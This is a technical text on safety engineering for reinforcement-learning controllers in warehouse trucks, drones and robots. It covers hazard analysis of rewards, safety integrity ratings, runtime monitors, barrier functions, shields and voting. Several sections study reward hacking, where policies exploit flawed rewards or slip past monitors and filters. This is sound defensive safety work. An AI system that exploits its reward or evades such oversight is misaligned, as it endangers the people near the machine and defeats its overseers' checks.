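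The document does have a term close to reward hacking, "value alignment", which requires behaviour to be "aligned with human values and with the expected human intent of the system". Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, quote this definition and find only a few short sections on the subject. They list five suggested methods: adversarial testing, an ethical framework, value specification, reward modelling and robustness testing. They study language models that steer cars, and judge that reward modelling for these is resource-intensive and mostly controlled by the model's developer. A company that trains its own truck controller does set the reward itself, but the document offers little help in analysing it.

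### Fault models and process FMEA

Clause 11.5 of TR 5469 covers methods for this analysis in about a page, beginning with fault models. A fault model is a deliberately simplified list of what can go wrong, in which one entry often stands for many physical effects. The team describes the system, divides it into elements and identifies the failure modes of each, for instance with guide words. If the team applies the model to every element, the analysis is complete at the chosen level of detail, but it can still miss anything the model leaves out.

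For machine learning, the clause lists four aspects to include: the data sets, the model, the learning process, and the connection between the machine learning life cycle and the safety life cycle. It does not mention the reward. The reward fits most naturally under the learning process, together with exploration, but a team that follows the list literally could examine the data sets and never check how the reward is defined.

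More recent work suggests a fuller list. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tells readers to look for the source of a failure in the reward, exploration, observations, available actions, simulator, evaluation protocol and safety layer, among other places. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Bora, 2026) argues that training a legged robot relies on four stand-ins, any of which can mislead. The reward stands in for the intended behaviour, and a curriculum gate (the rule that moves the robot on to harder exercises) stands in for competence. An evaluation statistic stands in for robustness, and a recorded reference motion stands in for a skill the robot can achieve.

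Bora trained a simulated humanoid 1.91 metres tall through four stages. One gate used an average error and advanced the robot at every check as fast as its rate limit allowed, although the robot lacked the skill the gate was meant to test. A balance test ranked a push of 0.5 metres per second as more dangerous than one of 2.0, because all the trials restarted together and the pushes kept arriving at related points in the walking cycle. The evidence comes from one robot on one laptop, so it shows that these errors can happen but not how common they are. Similar errors could occur with the truck. For example, a gate that admits it to crowded floors once its average clearance exceeds a metre would not detect a few very close passes.

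The clause then recommends failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), in which a team lists how each item could fail and what the effect would be. A process FMEA examines the steps of a process instead of the parts of a product. TR 5469 suggests it for offline training, to find and eliminate sources of bias and limitation, but gives no procedure.

Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues (2025), from the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics and the certification firm TÜV Rheinland, adapt failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to machine learning in *Introducing the ML FMEA*. They divide machine learning into eleven steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback from the field. At each step, the team doing the analysis uses guide words such as "missing", "incorrect" and "too little" to find possible failures, and records practices that might prevent them. The team scores each failure for severity,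 occurrence and difficulty of detection, then multiplies the scores to get a risk priority number. Schmitt and colleagues recommend leaving online learning disabled to prevent failures caused by learning in service.

The eleven steps suit models that learn from data sets, and none of them deals with a reward. *The ML FMEA in Action* (Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) adds a step for constructing "ground truth or reward signals" and a "Step Zero" for defining the problem and analysing hazards at system level. It applies the extended method to an autonomous vehicle and a humanoid robot, and replaces the usual scoring criteria, which had proved ambiguous for machine learning.

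On the truck, the detection score separates reward hacking from ordinary mistakes. Suppose the team scores from 1 to 10, with 10 for a failure that is almost impossible to detect. An error in the units of the time penalty might score 9 for severity, 4 for occurrence and 2 for detection, since a simple test of the code would find it. The product is 72. The scanner penalty might score 9, 4 and 9, which gives 324. The 2025 paper recommends watching training metrics in real time, but this would not lower the scanner penalty's detection score, because the tight turn raises the truck's reward and the engineer's chart would appear to show success. TR 5469 similarly warns, in a note on reward hacking, that a model's convergence in training does not guarantee the quality of the final product.

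### Guide words for a reward

The process industries developed the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) in the 1970s. Analysts use it to examine how a quantity can depart from what its designers intended, whereas they use FMEA to examine how an item can fail. *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (2016) describes how a team combines parameters such as flow or temperature with guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse". The team then discusses the causes and consequences of each combination, such as "no flow" or "reverse flow". This method can find hazards even when no part has broken, so it suits a reward that works as written.

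*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) uses SHARD, a variant for computer-based systems that applies guide words to the information passed between components. A reward is such information, since it is a number passed to the learning algorithm at every step. A SHARD table has columns for the guide word, deviation, possible causes, effects, means of detection and protection, and design recommendations. The table below uses the first four for the truck, with invented causes.

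| Guide word | Deviation in the reward | Possible cause | Effect on the truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No penalty for passing close to a person | The scanner does not cover the truck's sides | It cuts corners with people beside it |
| More | Lost time costs ten times too much | The program subtracts 0.1 points at each of ten steps a second, not once a second | It drives as fast as the floor's grip allows |
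| Less | A future collision counts for too little | With γ = 0.95, a 100-point penalty five seconds away counts for about 8 points | It brakes only when a person is very near |
| Reverse | Getting close to people earns points | The designers added 2 points for each successful stop in front of a person | It drives towards people in order to stop |
| Other than | Something other than a delivery earns points | A rack sensor counts a pallet each time the forks set it down | It lifts and drops one pallet over and over beside a picker |
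| Late | The collision penalty arrives after the action that caused it | A supervisor must confirm each collision, which takes a minute | It learns to avoid whatever it was doing a minute later |

The "more" row describes an ordinary programming fault that a careful code review would find. The problem in the "reverse" row would pass the same review because the code matches the designers' decision. It can be found only by asking what a truck could do to collect the bonus more often. Finding the problem in the "less" row takes arithmetic, since a 100-point penalty looks large until someone applies the discount factor.

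Guide words also work for exploration. "No" exploration near people leaves the policy untrained to act around them, and "more" could mean that the controller tries bolder actions than the practice floor was built for. "Late" covers the simple but serious mistake of forgetting to switch off random actions before release.

HAZOP has known weaknesses. *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* notes that the results depend heavily on the analysts' ability and are questionable when the boundary is vague, and that the number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable. With ten reward terms and six guide words, the truck's team would have 60 entries to discuss before considering how two terms interact. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) adds that the existing guide words are unproven for machine learning and might miss some deviations.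 For example, the table has no guide word for a penalty that can be dodged, and the scanner problem appears under "no" only because someone thought of the truck's sides.

Engineers can test some entries by experiment. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Rolling Technique on Realistic Human Models using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a policy for a robot that rolls injured people over. The researchers removed the reward terms one at a time, retrained the policy each time, and ran it 100 times on each of five simulated bodies. In effect, they applied the guide word "no" to every term. Without the penalty on force, the policy could earn a higher raw reward by pushing much harder. Without the penalty on jerky movement, the safety metrics stayed about the same, but the robot completed the task less often and could change its force instantaneously, which can injure a patient. The second result is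 more worrying for a safety engineer because the chosen safety metrics did not reflect the danger.

Correcting one row can also invalidate another. In conventional software, engineers usually design the measures against different risks so that they don't interfere, and check each separately. TR 5469 explains that this approach fails for trained models, because data added to reduce one risk also affects the measures against others. The same applies to reward terms, since the policy responds to their sum. The team should therefore recheck the whole table after any change to the truck's reward.

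### Starting from the unsafe action

A table of reward deviations covers only the problems that begin in the reward. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed, starts instead with the actions that a controller takes. For an action such as slowing down, the analyst asks whether it would be dangerous to omit it, take it when it is not needed, take it too early or too late, or stop it too soon or continue it too long. The draft of ISO/PAS 8800 includes a worked STPA example in an annex.

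STPA normally relies on a diagram of the control system, which an end-to-end policy doesn't provide, so Senczyszyn and colleagues divided the mission instead of the controller. They trained a simulated delivery drone for 20 million steps to fly through a forest, then tested it separately on take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. The operating requirements included staying at least 0.25 metres from obstacles.

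The obstacle test required the drone to fly round a single tree, with 20 runs at each wind speed. It succeeded in every run in still air and at 2.25 metres per second, in 95% of runs at 4.5, in 55% at 9 and in 40% at 18. With a cluster of three trees and no wind, it succeeded in 90% of runs. The researchers attributed most failures to the drone reacting too weakly or too strongly to the obstacle. Even with one tree and no wind, the drone came closer to the tree than the minimum distance. The researchers therefore changed the reward to penalise flying too close to obstacles and trained the drone further in wind, but they did not report how it performed afterwards.

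The finding about distance is a good argument for the method, because the drone would have passed on its success rate alone. The problem came to light because the hazard list included "violates minimum separation". The paper's conclusion that the drone was safe to deploy in winds up to 4.5 metres per second is much harder to accept, since the drone broke its own separation requirement in still air and failed one run in 20 at 4.5 metres per second. Twenty successes in 20 runs are also weak evidence, because a drone that fails 13% of the time would still achieve that in about one in 16 sets of 20 runs. Senczyszyn and colleagues say that the method cannot guarantee finding every way to a loss and that it assumes the simulation is faithful.

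### Rating one event and writing a requirement

The team can now rate the event from the first row of the guide-word table, in which the truck cuts a corner at two metres per second with a person beside it. ISO 26262 has the most transparent scheme, although in practice the team would use the similar scales of IEC 62061 because the truck is not a road vehicle. ISO 26262 rates severity from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal), exposure from E0 (incredible) to E4 (more than 10% of operating time), and controllability from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control). Together, the three ratings give an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, where D is the most demanding, or "QM" if ordinary quality management is enough. If no rating is zero, the sum of the three numbers determines the result: 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives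 A, and anything lower gives QM.

A one-tonne truck that pins someone against a steel rack can kill them, so severity is S3. People stand near the rack ends for more than a tenth of the operating time, which makes exposure E4. Someone caught between the truck and the rack cannot escape, so controllability is C3. The total is 10, or ASIL D. If the team could show that most people would have time to step clear, controllability would be C2 and the event would drop to ASIL C.

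This calculation doesn't depend on how likely the policy is to cut corners, which is useful because nobody could estimate the probability that training will produce a policy that exploits a penalty. The risk graph in IEC 61508, however, requires the probability of the unwanted event, along with its consequence, people's exposure and their chance of avoiding it. For a learned behavior, it is prudent to choose the highest probability category, because a truck that has learned the tight turn will repeat it at every corner.

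Exposure needs more care than usual because the policy's choice of route can affect how often the truck meets people. If the warehouse allows people into an aisle for one hour of the 168-hour week, that is 0.6% of the time, which is E2, and the rating falls to ASIL B. But if the aisle is quicker during that hour because the other trucks stay out, the policy could learn to use it then, and the truck could spend a much larger share of its driving near people. The team should therefore rate the exposure that the policy could create, not the exposure recorded with human drivers.

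The rating applies to a safety goal, in this case that the truck must not crush or strike a person while turning. To turn this goal into a requirement, the team calculates how far away the truck must detect a person. The existing protective stop halts the truck within 1.5 seconds of detecting someone. If 0.3 seconds is reaction time and the truck then brakes evenly from two metres per second, it travels 0.6 metres before braking and 1.2 metres while braking, a total of 1.8 metres. The requirement could therefore read: "While turning, the truck shall detect any person within two metres on the inside of the turn and stop before contact."

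No change to the reward can meet this requirement while the scanner covers only the floor ahead. The truck needs another sensor, and the team learns this from the hazard analysis before spending time adjusting penalties. Because the requirement doesn't refer to the reward or to learning, the team can check it on the finished truck whichever component implements it. But if the team assigns the requirement to the learned controller, the controller becomes part of a safety function and moves to usage level A1.

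*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists the inputs from which ISO/PAS 8800 recommends deriving an AI component's safety requirements. They include the functional requirements, the safety requirements already assigned to the AI system, the definition of its input space, the results of safety analyses and insufficiencies found in operation. The reward is not among them, so carmakers can bring it into the requirements only through the safety analyses. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle has already been broken down into measurable targets for the component. The paper says this has not been done for cars that drive themselves but can hand control back to a person.

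The exploration chain leads to a requirement for the training site: "Opening any gate to the practice floor shall cut the truck's drive power." This requirement has to be in force before the first training run, so the team cannot leave it for the specification of the finished truck.

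## Surrounding the component with a safety function that does not learn

The truck must now stop for anyone within two metres on the inside of a turn. The team could keep training the learned controller until it appears to do this, or give the job to a function that does not learn. According to Clause 10 of TR 5469 (Bureau of Indian Standards edition), an architecture that can tolerate a failure without losing its safety properties is preferable to improving the quality of the AI alone.

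Better training reduces the number of mistakes but does not show which ones remain, and more training does not correct a flawed reward. TR 5469 notes that for models with many continuous inputs, testing gives a statistical confidence interval on the error, with no hard upper bound, and does so only if the test data resemble what the model encounters in service.

Suppose the controller steers at someone once in 100 hours, and an independent stop fails in one of every 100,000 such cases. A collision then happens about once in 10 million hours. To get the same result from training alone, the team would have to make the controller steer at people 100,000 times less often, and then prove it. The stop uses conventional logic, which engineers already know how to specify and test.

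TR 5469 gives three options, which a designer can use alone or together: a monitor that switches to a backup, a supervisor that keeps the outputs within a safe envelope, and redundant learned components with voting.

### A monitor that switches to a back-up

The learned controller operates the system while a monitor checks for signs of trouble. When the monitor detects one, the system switches to a back-up built without AI, which may be a slower controller or simply a power cut.

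The monitor can check the controller's inputs, outputs or internal state. An input monitor raises an alarm when sensor data are out of distribution (unlike the training data), as might happen when the warehouse has a new reflective floor. An output monitor compares commands with a known boundary or with another model. An internal-state monitor uses measures such as the strength of neuron activations or an estimate of the network's uncertainty.

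Input and uncertainty monitors would both miss the tight turn from the hazard analysis. People stand beside racks every day, so the inputs are familiar, and the network's uncertainty would be low because training rewarded the manoeuvre thousands of times. Only an output monitor with a boundary that covers the truck's sides would catch the turn. The alarm must also leave the truck enough distance to stop. At two metres per second the truck needs 1.8 metres, so an alarm at one metre is too late.

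Detecting unfamiliar conditions is harder for a learned controller than for an image classifier, because the controller's own actions shape what it encounters next. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested eight detectors on a controller trained to land a simulated spacecraft. Each run introduced one of nine kinds of fault a third of the way through, with 20 runs per fault. The main measure, AUROC, is the probability that a detector scores a faulty moment higher than a normal one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

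The best detector scored at least 0.998 on noisy, missing or scrambled sensor readings, but only 0.697 when the readings arrived late. When the fault changed the craft's response only while the main engine was firing, the best score was 0.636, and that detector raised no alarm before the runs ended. A comparable fault on the truck would be a brake that weakens only when the controller uses it.

In a later, larger test, the same researchers compared fifteen detectors on six simulated tasks, with ten separately trained controllers for each (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026, *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*). The best detector, which checks whether each change of state is a likely result of the action taken, averaged 0.958. With its threshold set to flag 95% of faulty moments, it also flagged 12.8% of normal ones. On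 a truck that makes ten decisions a second, that is more than one false flag a second on average. The 0.958 average covers only the four faults that the researchers could calibrate on all six tasks. It excludes the two hardest faults from the earlier test, which failed calibration on four of the tasks, so the higher score does not show that detectors can now catch them.

A back-up controller can be useful even when the monitor is imperfect. In *Improving the Resilience of Quadrotors in Underground Environments*, Ward, Paral and colleagues (2025) flew a simulated drone under a fast learned controller and switched to a slower conventional one when the surroundings looked unfamiliar. They ran 100 flights in each environment. The table shows the results for the two environments that differed from those used in training.

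| Controller | Space with pillars: success, mean time | Large cave: success, mean time |
|---|---|---|
| Learned only | 71%, 28 s | 76%, 38 s |
| Learned, with switching | 92%, 51 s | 84%, 51 s |
| Conventional only | 94%, 60 s | 86%, 133 s |

Switching by the monitor recovered most of the lost reliability, but the conventional controller alone was still slightly more reliable in both places. The reason to add the learned controller was speed. With switching, the drone took less than half as long in the large cave as it did under the conventional controller.

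The back-up can keep the machine running instead of stopping it. In *Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems*, Saxena and Scheinker (2026) switch a particle accelerator from a learned controller to one that adjusts the settings without a model of the machine.

*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (Morikawa and Matsubara, 2020) describes the independence that IEC 61508 requires between a learned component and its monitor. Engineers must look for and remove any single cause that could disable both, and any way a failure in one could spread to the other. The monitor then takes on the integrity level originally assigned to the learned component, and the component can be treated as not safety-related. TR 5469 is stricter on this last point, since a controller that affects how often the monitor must act remains at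 usage level C.

For the truck, independence means a separate sensor, processor and power supply, and a way to cut the drive without going through the controller. Most out-of-distribution detectors are also fitted to data, so a safety function that relies on such a detector contains a learned component at level A1. If the detector and the controller share training data, both may fail in situations that the data does not cover.

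### Why a fixed limit is not enough

A supervisor with a safe envelope restricts every command to a range that engineers have judged safe, without waiting for an alarm. TR 5469 also calls this arrangement a safety cage. In the simplest version, fixed logic calculates upper and lower bounds from the sensor readings and clips the controller's output to stay within them.

This fails on a machine with inertia. Suppose the rule is "Within one metre of a person, command zero speed." The truck comes within a metre at two metres per second, and the supervisor immediately commands zero speed. The truck travels 0.6 metres before the brakes act and has 0.4 metres left to slow down, so it hits the person at about 1.6 metres per second even though every command obeyed the rule.

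The team could instead cap the truck's speed everywhere at 1.4 metres per second, which is slow enough for it to stop within a metre. The truck would then also drive slowly down empty aisles. TR 5469 warns that simple limits can inhibit a learned component so much that it behaves like the limiter, which removes the reason for using the component.

### A barrier function for the truck

The permitted command must depend on both distance and speed. TR 5469 points to barrier functions, which come from control theory and express the remaining safety margin as a single number, *h*.

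Let *d* be the distance to a person standing in the truck's path and *v* the truck's speed. As before, a command takes 0.3 seconds to act, and the brakes then slow the truck at *b* = 1.67 metres per second squared. The team also wants a gap of *m* = 0.2 metres when the truck stops. Because of the delay, the supervisor uses the distance *D* that will remain when a command sent now takes effect. At a steady speed, *D* = *d* − 0.3*v*. Braking then takes a further *v*²/2*b*, so the distance to spare is

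$$h = D - m - \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

The safe set consists of all states with *h* ≥ 0, in which the truck can still stop in time. To keep it there, the supervisor limits how fast *h* may fall:

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h$$

The positive constant α sets how quickly the truck's margin *h* may decrease. The margin can fall quickly when it is large, but the permitted rate shrinks as *h* shrinks and reaches zero at the boundary. A truck that starts in the safe set therefore stays in it.

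*D* falls at rate *v*, and the speed changes at the commanded acceleration *a*, so *dh*/*dt* = −*v* − *va*/*b*. Putting this into the condition gives a limit on the command:

$$a \le b\left(\frac{\alpha h}{v} - 1\right)$$

At the boundary, the limit is −*b*, or full braking. The brakes can deliver that, so a permitted command always exists. Further from the boundary, the limit is less strict. If α is 1 per second, the truck is moving at one metre per second and the person is two metres ahead, then *h* is 1.2 metres and the limit is 0.33 metres per second squared. The supervisor would pass on a command of 0.2 from the policy unchanged, but would reduce a command of 1 to 0.33.

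Setting *h* to zero gives the highest steady speed at each distance. If someone is walking towards the truck, the calculation also subtracts the distance they walk while the truck reacts and brakes.

| Distance to the person | Person standing still | Person approaching at 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 2 metres | 2.0 m/s | 1.2 m/s |
| 0.8 metres | 1.0 m/s | 0.3 m/s |

The two-metre requirement was based on a person standing still. For a person walking towards the truck, detection has to start at 3.5 metres for the truck to keep travelling at two metres per second.

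The proof depends on its assumptions about how well the truck brakes and where people can appear. If a wet floor halves the braking, a truck travelling at the permitted two metres per second when it is two metres from a stationary person will hit them at about 1.3 metres per second. If someone steps out half a metre ahead of a fast truck, the state is immediately outside the safe set and no command can prevent a collision. Near rack ends, the supervisor therefore has to treat any area it cannot observe as occupied.

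In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) encountered a related problem with simulated teams of robots. Their barrier measures only distance, which acceleration affects indirectly, so they apply the condition in two stages. Even then, a robot coasting towards an obstacle may have no acceleration that satisfies the condition. The filter then allows a violation but penalises it, which gives up the strict guarantee.

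TR 5469 adds that these sets are usually conservative and do not steer a system back towards safer states. It suggests using the barrier to trigger a conventional stabilising controller, thereby combining the envelope with the back-up.

A supervisor of this kind stops a dangerous command whether it comes from a hacked reward, random exploration or a software bug, so it can work without an explanation of why the policy chose that command. However, it only catches dangers that show up in distance and speed. A pallet sliding off the forks does not change *h*, and the hard braking that the barrier requires could throw the pallet forward. Without a side sensor, the supervisor would also allow the tight turn.

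Some filters predict the consequences of an action by simulation instead of using a formula. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026) tested a look-ahead filter with an exact simulator, which made its predictions perfect, on robot policies in eight combinations of policy and benchmark. The share of safe episodes rose in all eight, by 11.5 to 30.8 percentage points. In one combination the share rose from 40.4% to 63.4%, so more than a third of the episodes were still unsafe. Besides predicting harm, a filter has to find a better action.

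### Replacing a forbidden action

Shielding applies the same idea to a policy that chooses from a list of separate actions. The shield checks each action the policy proposes before it reaches the motors, letting permitted actions through and replacing forbidden ones with permitted ones. Unlike a switch to a back-up, this lets the policy choose again at the next step.

To build a shield for the small version of the truck's controller, which has 1,000 states and five actions, engineers first mark every state in which the truck touches someone. They then forbid any action that could lead to a marked state, mark every state that has no permitted action left, and repeat these two steps until nothing changes. This also rules out states in which the truck has not yet hit anyone but can no longer avoid it. An assessor can check the resulting table of 5,000 entries, each "allowed" or "forbidden".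 The table is somewhat cautious because any speed in the band from one to two metres per second has to be treated as two.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses "shield" for methods that work on such simplified, finite models and "safety filter" for methods that work on the original, often continuous, state. It defines a perfect filter as one whose output is safe whatever the policy proposes, and which leaves a proposal unchanged if it was already safe. Shields can also guard a controller during training, when they have to act far more often.

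### Redundancy with voting

The third option uses several learned components and compares or combines their outputs. A vote detects disagreement. If three policies each misjudge 1% of corners independently, at least two will be wrong at about one corner in 3,400. If all three share a tenth of their errors, that rate rises to at least one in 1,000.

Policies trained on the same reward are likely to share errors. All three could learn the tight turn and vote for it unanimously. Running one network three times is even weaker, since it can catch only transient hardware faults.

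TR 5469 therefore recommends combining redundancy with diversity, for example in teams, training data, problem formulations, hardware and sensors. For the truck, the most useful differences would be separately written rewards and a sensor that covers the sides. The document leaves open how much models trained under the same conditions differ. A developer who relies on redundancy has to show, including through simulation, that the networks do not fail together.

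Combining outputs can create a new hazard. If one policy steers left of a person and another steers right, the average of the two paths leads straight into the person. A voter has to choose between whole manoeuvres and needs a safe default when no two agree.

Morikawa and Matsubara suggest that if three or more components are independent, a simultaneous failure of all of them could count as a "safe fault" under ISO 26262 and need no further safety measures. But they accept that each component may still need measures against systematic failure at the original integrity level. Errors in learned policies are mainly systematic, so having to keep those measures removes most of the benefit.

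### An envelope for an industrial robot

The German research institute Fraunhofer IKS built an architecture of this type for the technology company Hitachi between August 2024 and March 2025, according to the institute's *Sicherheitsarchitektur für KI-Komponenten in der Produktion* (2026). A simulated robot arm trained by reinforcement learning had to move a workpiece to a target position without hitting a worker who entered its workspace in different ways.

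In *Architectural Mitigation of Control AI Risk Factors for Safe Human-Robot-Collaboration*, Kreutz, Beck and colleagues (2026) present their process for selecting run-time measures as their main contribution. They started with a list of generic AI risk factors, judged how each affected the robot, and chose a measure for those that mattered. The measures are self-protecting, self-monitoring or self-checking, and together they form an "AI Safety Envelope" around the learned function. Fraunhofer IKS's *Safety Architecture for AI Components in Production* describes the envelope as an implementation of the architectural measures in TR 5469.

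In the researchers' 10,000 simulated scenarios, every measure raised the share that ended safely, and all of them together raised it more than any one alone. This supports combining the measures, although the institute's project description doesn't give the size of the gain. The envelope also intervened in some scenarios that the robot would have completed safely by itself, but the institute judged the resulting loss of productivity acceptable.

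### Objections to supervising a learned controller

Because the safety function can intervene unnecessarily, a common objection is that an envelope tight enough to be safe leaves nothing for learning to improve. The survey *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (2026) notes that overly conservative stops reduce efficiency in industry.

Oh and colleagues prove that a policy trained and operated behind a perfect filter can match the long-run performance of the best policy that never breaks the safety rules. They also tested two approximate filters on a simulated car with two tasks, training five times on each task. One filter simulated each proposed action followed by a fallback manoeuvre, and allowed the action only if the car could still come to a safe stop. With this filter, the car never broke the safety rules, and its final performance matched or exceeded that of two standard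 methods. The other filter used a learned estimate of safety and reduced violations but did not eliminate them.

The proof requires a filter that intervenes only when necessary, and exact methods of computing one do not scale beyond about six state variables. Stopping is usually safe for the truck, unlike for a drone in flight. The objection is therefore right about crude limits but not about supervision in general. In a crowded aisle, though, where people walk towards the truck from less than a metre away, any controller would have to slow to 0.3 metres per second. Learning would have to help in some other way, such as by choosing emptier routes.

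Critics also point out that a monitor detects only the hazards its designers listed. One reply is to search for failures automatically. *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (2026) looks for conditions in which a learned controller for computer networks does worse than a conventional one, then turns them into readable rules for when to correct the controller. But such a search finds only failures that lower its chosen score. If that score were the truck's reward, the search would miss the tight turn, because the turn raises the reward.

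Another reply is to learn the filter as well. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) does this for hazards that are hard to write as equations, such as spilling the contents of a bag. With a competent robot policy, the filter avoided needless overrides, and the only violation was one spilled sweet. However, the safety function then contains machine learning and needs its own justification. Both replies still require a thorough hazard analysis, so this objection remains largely valid.

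The most serious worry is that a policy may come to depend on the filter that supervises it. Gadipudi and colleagues trained three simulated robots with a standard algorithm behind a filter, and when they removed the filter, the robots collided in 98.3% of episodes. During training, the filter had replaced many different dangerous actions with the same safe one, so the policy was never trained on the consequences of the dangerous actions.

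The researchers' remedy is to train the policy to imitate the filter, especially in artificial near-collisions that never occur in filtered training. Policies trained this way used only local sensing and had no collisions in 1,800 episodes when tested without a filter. With 16 robots instead of three, collisions occurred in 7% of episodes.

Other methods keep the filter permanently. In *FAITH* (2026), the policy trains through the filter and adapts to its interventions, and the task reward has no safety term. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same filter in training and in service, so the policy learns to avoid unnecessary overrides.

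Keeping the filter prevents the sudden collapse, but the policy still relies on the stop. It triggers the stop more often, and this higher demand rate invalidates the estimate of one collision in 10 million hours. The team should therefore also run the policy in simulation with the supervisor disabled and count how often it hits someone.

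## Designing the reward and detecting reward hacking

A supervisor can stop many of the dangerous actions that a badly designed reward encourages, but the policy will keep attempting them. The team also needs a well-designed reward and a way to detect when the policy learns to exploit the reward's remaining flaws. Clause 8.4.3.1 of TR 5469 (Bureau of Indian Standards edition) covers this in one paragraph, with an example and two remedies.

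### The camera that follows people

Suppose the camera from the hazard analysis can watch one of four sectors at a time and earns one point for every step in which it detects somebody. If one person is on the floor, a camera that sweeps the sectors in turn detects them on one step in four and averages 0.25 points per step. A camera that follows the person earns 1.0 per step, so training favours following, which leaves the other three sectors unwatched. A second person who walks into one of those sectors could stay there undetected all day, whereas a sweeping camera would detect them within four steps.

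Adding people to the floor does not correct the incentive. Sweeping earns 0.5 points per step when two sectors are occupied and 0.75 when three are, and it matches following only when every sector is occupied. An obvious test, in which one person walks onto an empty floor, would also miss the flaw, because a camera that searches until it finds somebody and then stays on them will pass. The test needs two people in different sectors.

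The clause's first remedy is an "adversarial" reward, in which an independent system checks the learned component's reward claims and then learns to counter that component. In this example, every detection is true, so the verifier confirms every point and following still earns 1.0.

Letting the verifier adapt helps a little more. Suppose it learns to withhold the point if the camera detected the same person on the previous step. The camera can then look away for one step and back, which earns 0.5 points per step and leaves two sectors unwatched. If the verifier requires three steps without a detection, the camera can still earn 0.25 points per step by pointing at an empty sector in between. That only equals the reward for sweeping, so training still doesn't favor the sweep. Each adaptation also changes the reward, so the team has no fixed version to review.

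A verifier is more useful when the reward depends on a false measurement. If the camera's network mistook a coat on a hook for a person, a second sensor would expose the error. A side sensor would likewise detect the people at the truck's sides whom the scanner misses on tight turns. The 5-point penalty would then apply on one tight turn in 50, as it does on wide turns, and the tight turn's advantage would shrink from 0.29 points to 0.2. The remaining 0.2 comes from the two seconds saved. Accurate measurement would not remove it, because it depends on how the reward weighs time against close passes. The team would have to penalize the closer passes that tight turns produce by more than 15 points each, because 15 points on one turn in 50 averages 0.3, which equals the 0.2 gained from saving time plus the 0.1 average penalty on wide turns.

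The second remedy is a separate reward, trained in advance, that depends only on the desired outcome and has no direct relationship to the component it judges. For the camera, this reward would ignore detections and depend on coverage. If the camera earns a point only for viewing a sector it has not viewed in the previous three steps, sweeping earns 1.0 per step and following earns nothing after the first step.

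Training can exploit this reward too, because it depends on where the camera points, even if the network could not recognise anyone there. If the network needs a steady picture for half a second, a careful sweep earns two points a second. A camera that spends only a tenth of a second on each sector earns ten points a second, but the network recognises nobody.

A reward closer to the real purpose would subtract a point whenever somebody goes undetected for more than, say, three seconds, so both following and spinning would lose points. A simulator can calculate this reward because it has the position of every simulated person, but those positions are not known on a real floor. The result also depends on how the simulated people behave. If they all enter by the same door and stay near it, the camera can score perfectly by watching the door.

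The second remedy therefore suits the clause's own example better, but the difficulty then lies in defining the outcome. This leaves open whether a team could ever write a reward that cannot be exploited.

### When two rewards rank behaviour differently

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. They compare the reward the designers wrote, called the proxy, with a "true" reward that captures what they want. Let *J*₁(π) and *J*₂(π) be the expected returns of a policy π under the two rewards. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

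$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

The camera's detection reward and the coverage its owners want are a hackable pair because switching from sweeping (π) to following (π′) increases the reward but reduces coverage.

The paper's main example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. If the proxy reward omits only the kitchen, the pair of proxy and true rewards is unhackable, because no set of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. If the proxy counts only the attic, the pair is hackable, because the proxy ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy can also ignore some differences in value without becoming hackable. If the rooms' true values are 1, 1.5 and 2 points, a proxy that gives one point for each is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth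 3 points instead, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone, although they are worth only 2.5 points.

Skalse and colleagues prove that a sensible simplification of the reward is not usually safe once the robot can also act with varying probabilities. On any set of policies that leaves room for small changes in every direction, two rewards can be unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or if one gives every policy the same score. The result still holds if the set contains only policies that score close to the best.

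A policy's return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, with the rewards as the weights. Suppose each delivery is truly worth 1 point to the warehouse and each close pass is worth minus 10, but the team writes minus 9 for a close pass. A new route that adds 9.5 deliveries and one close pass then gains half a point on the written reward but loses half a point on the true one. If the written and true rewards rank policies differently, and policies can vary smoothly, some change in policy will raise the written return while lowering the true one.

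Skalse and colleagues claimed that, for a finite set of policies, an unhackable and non-equivalent proxy always exists if at least two policies behave differently. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the condition to require that the policies' visit counts, meaning the discounted number of times each policy takes each action in each state, do not all lie on one line. The visit counts of only two policies always lie on one line, and any proxy that distinguishes between the two policies must rank them either the same way as the true reward or the opposite way.

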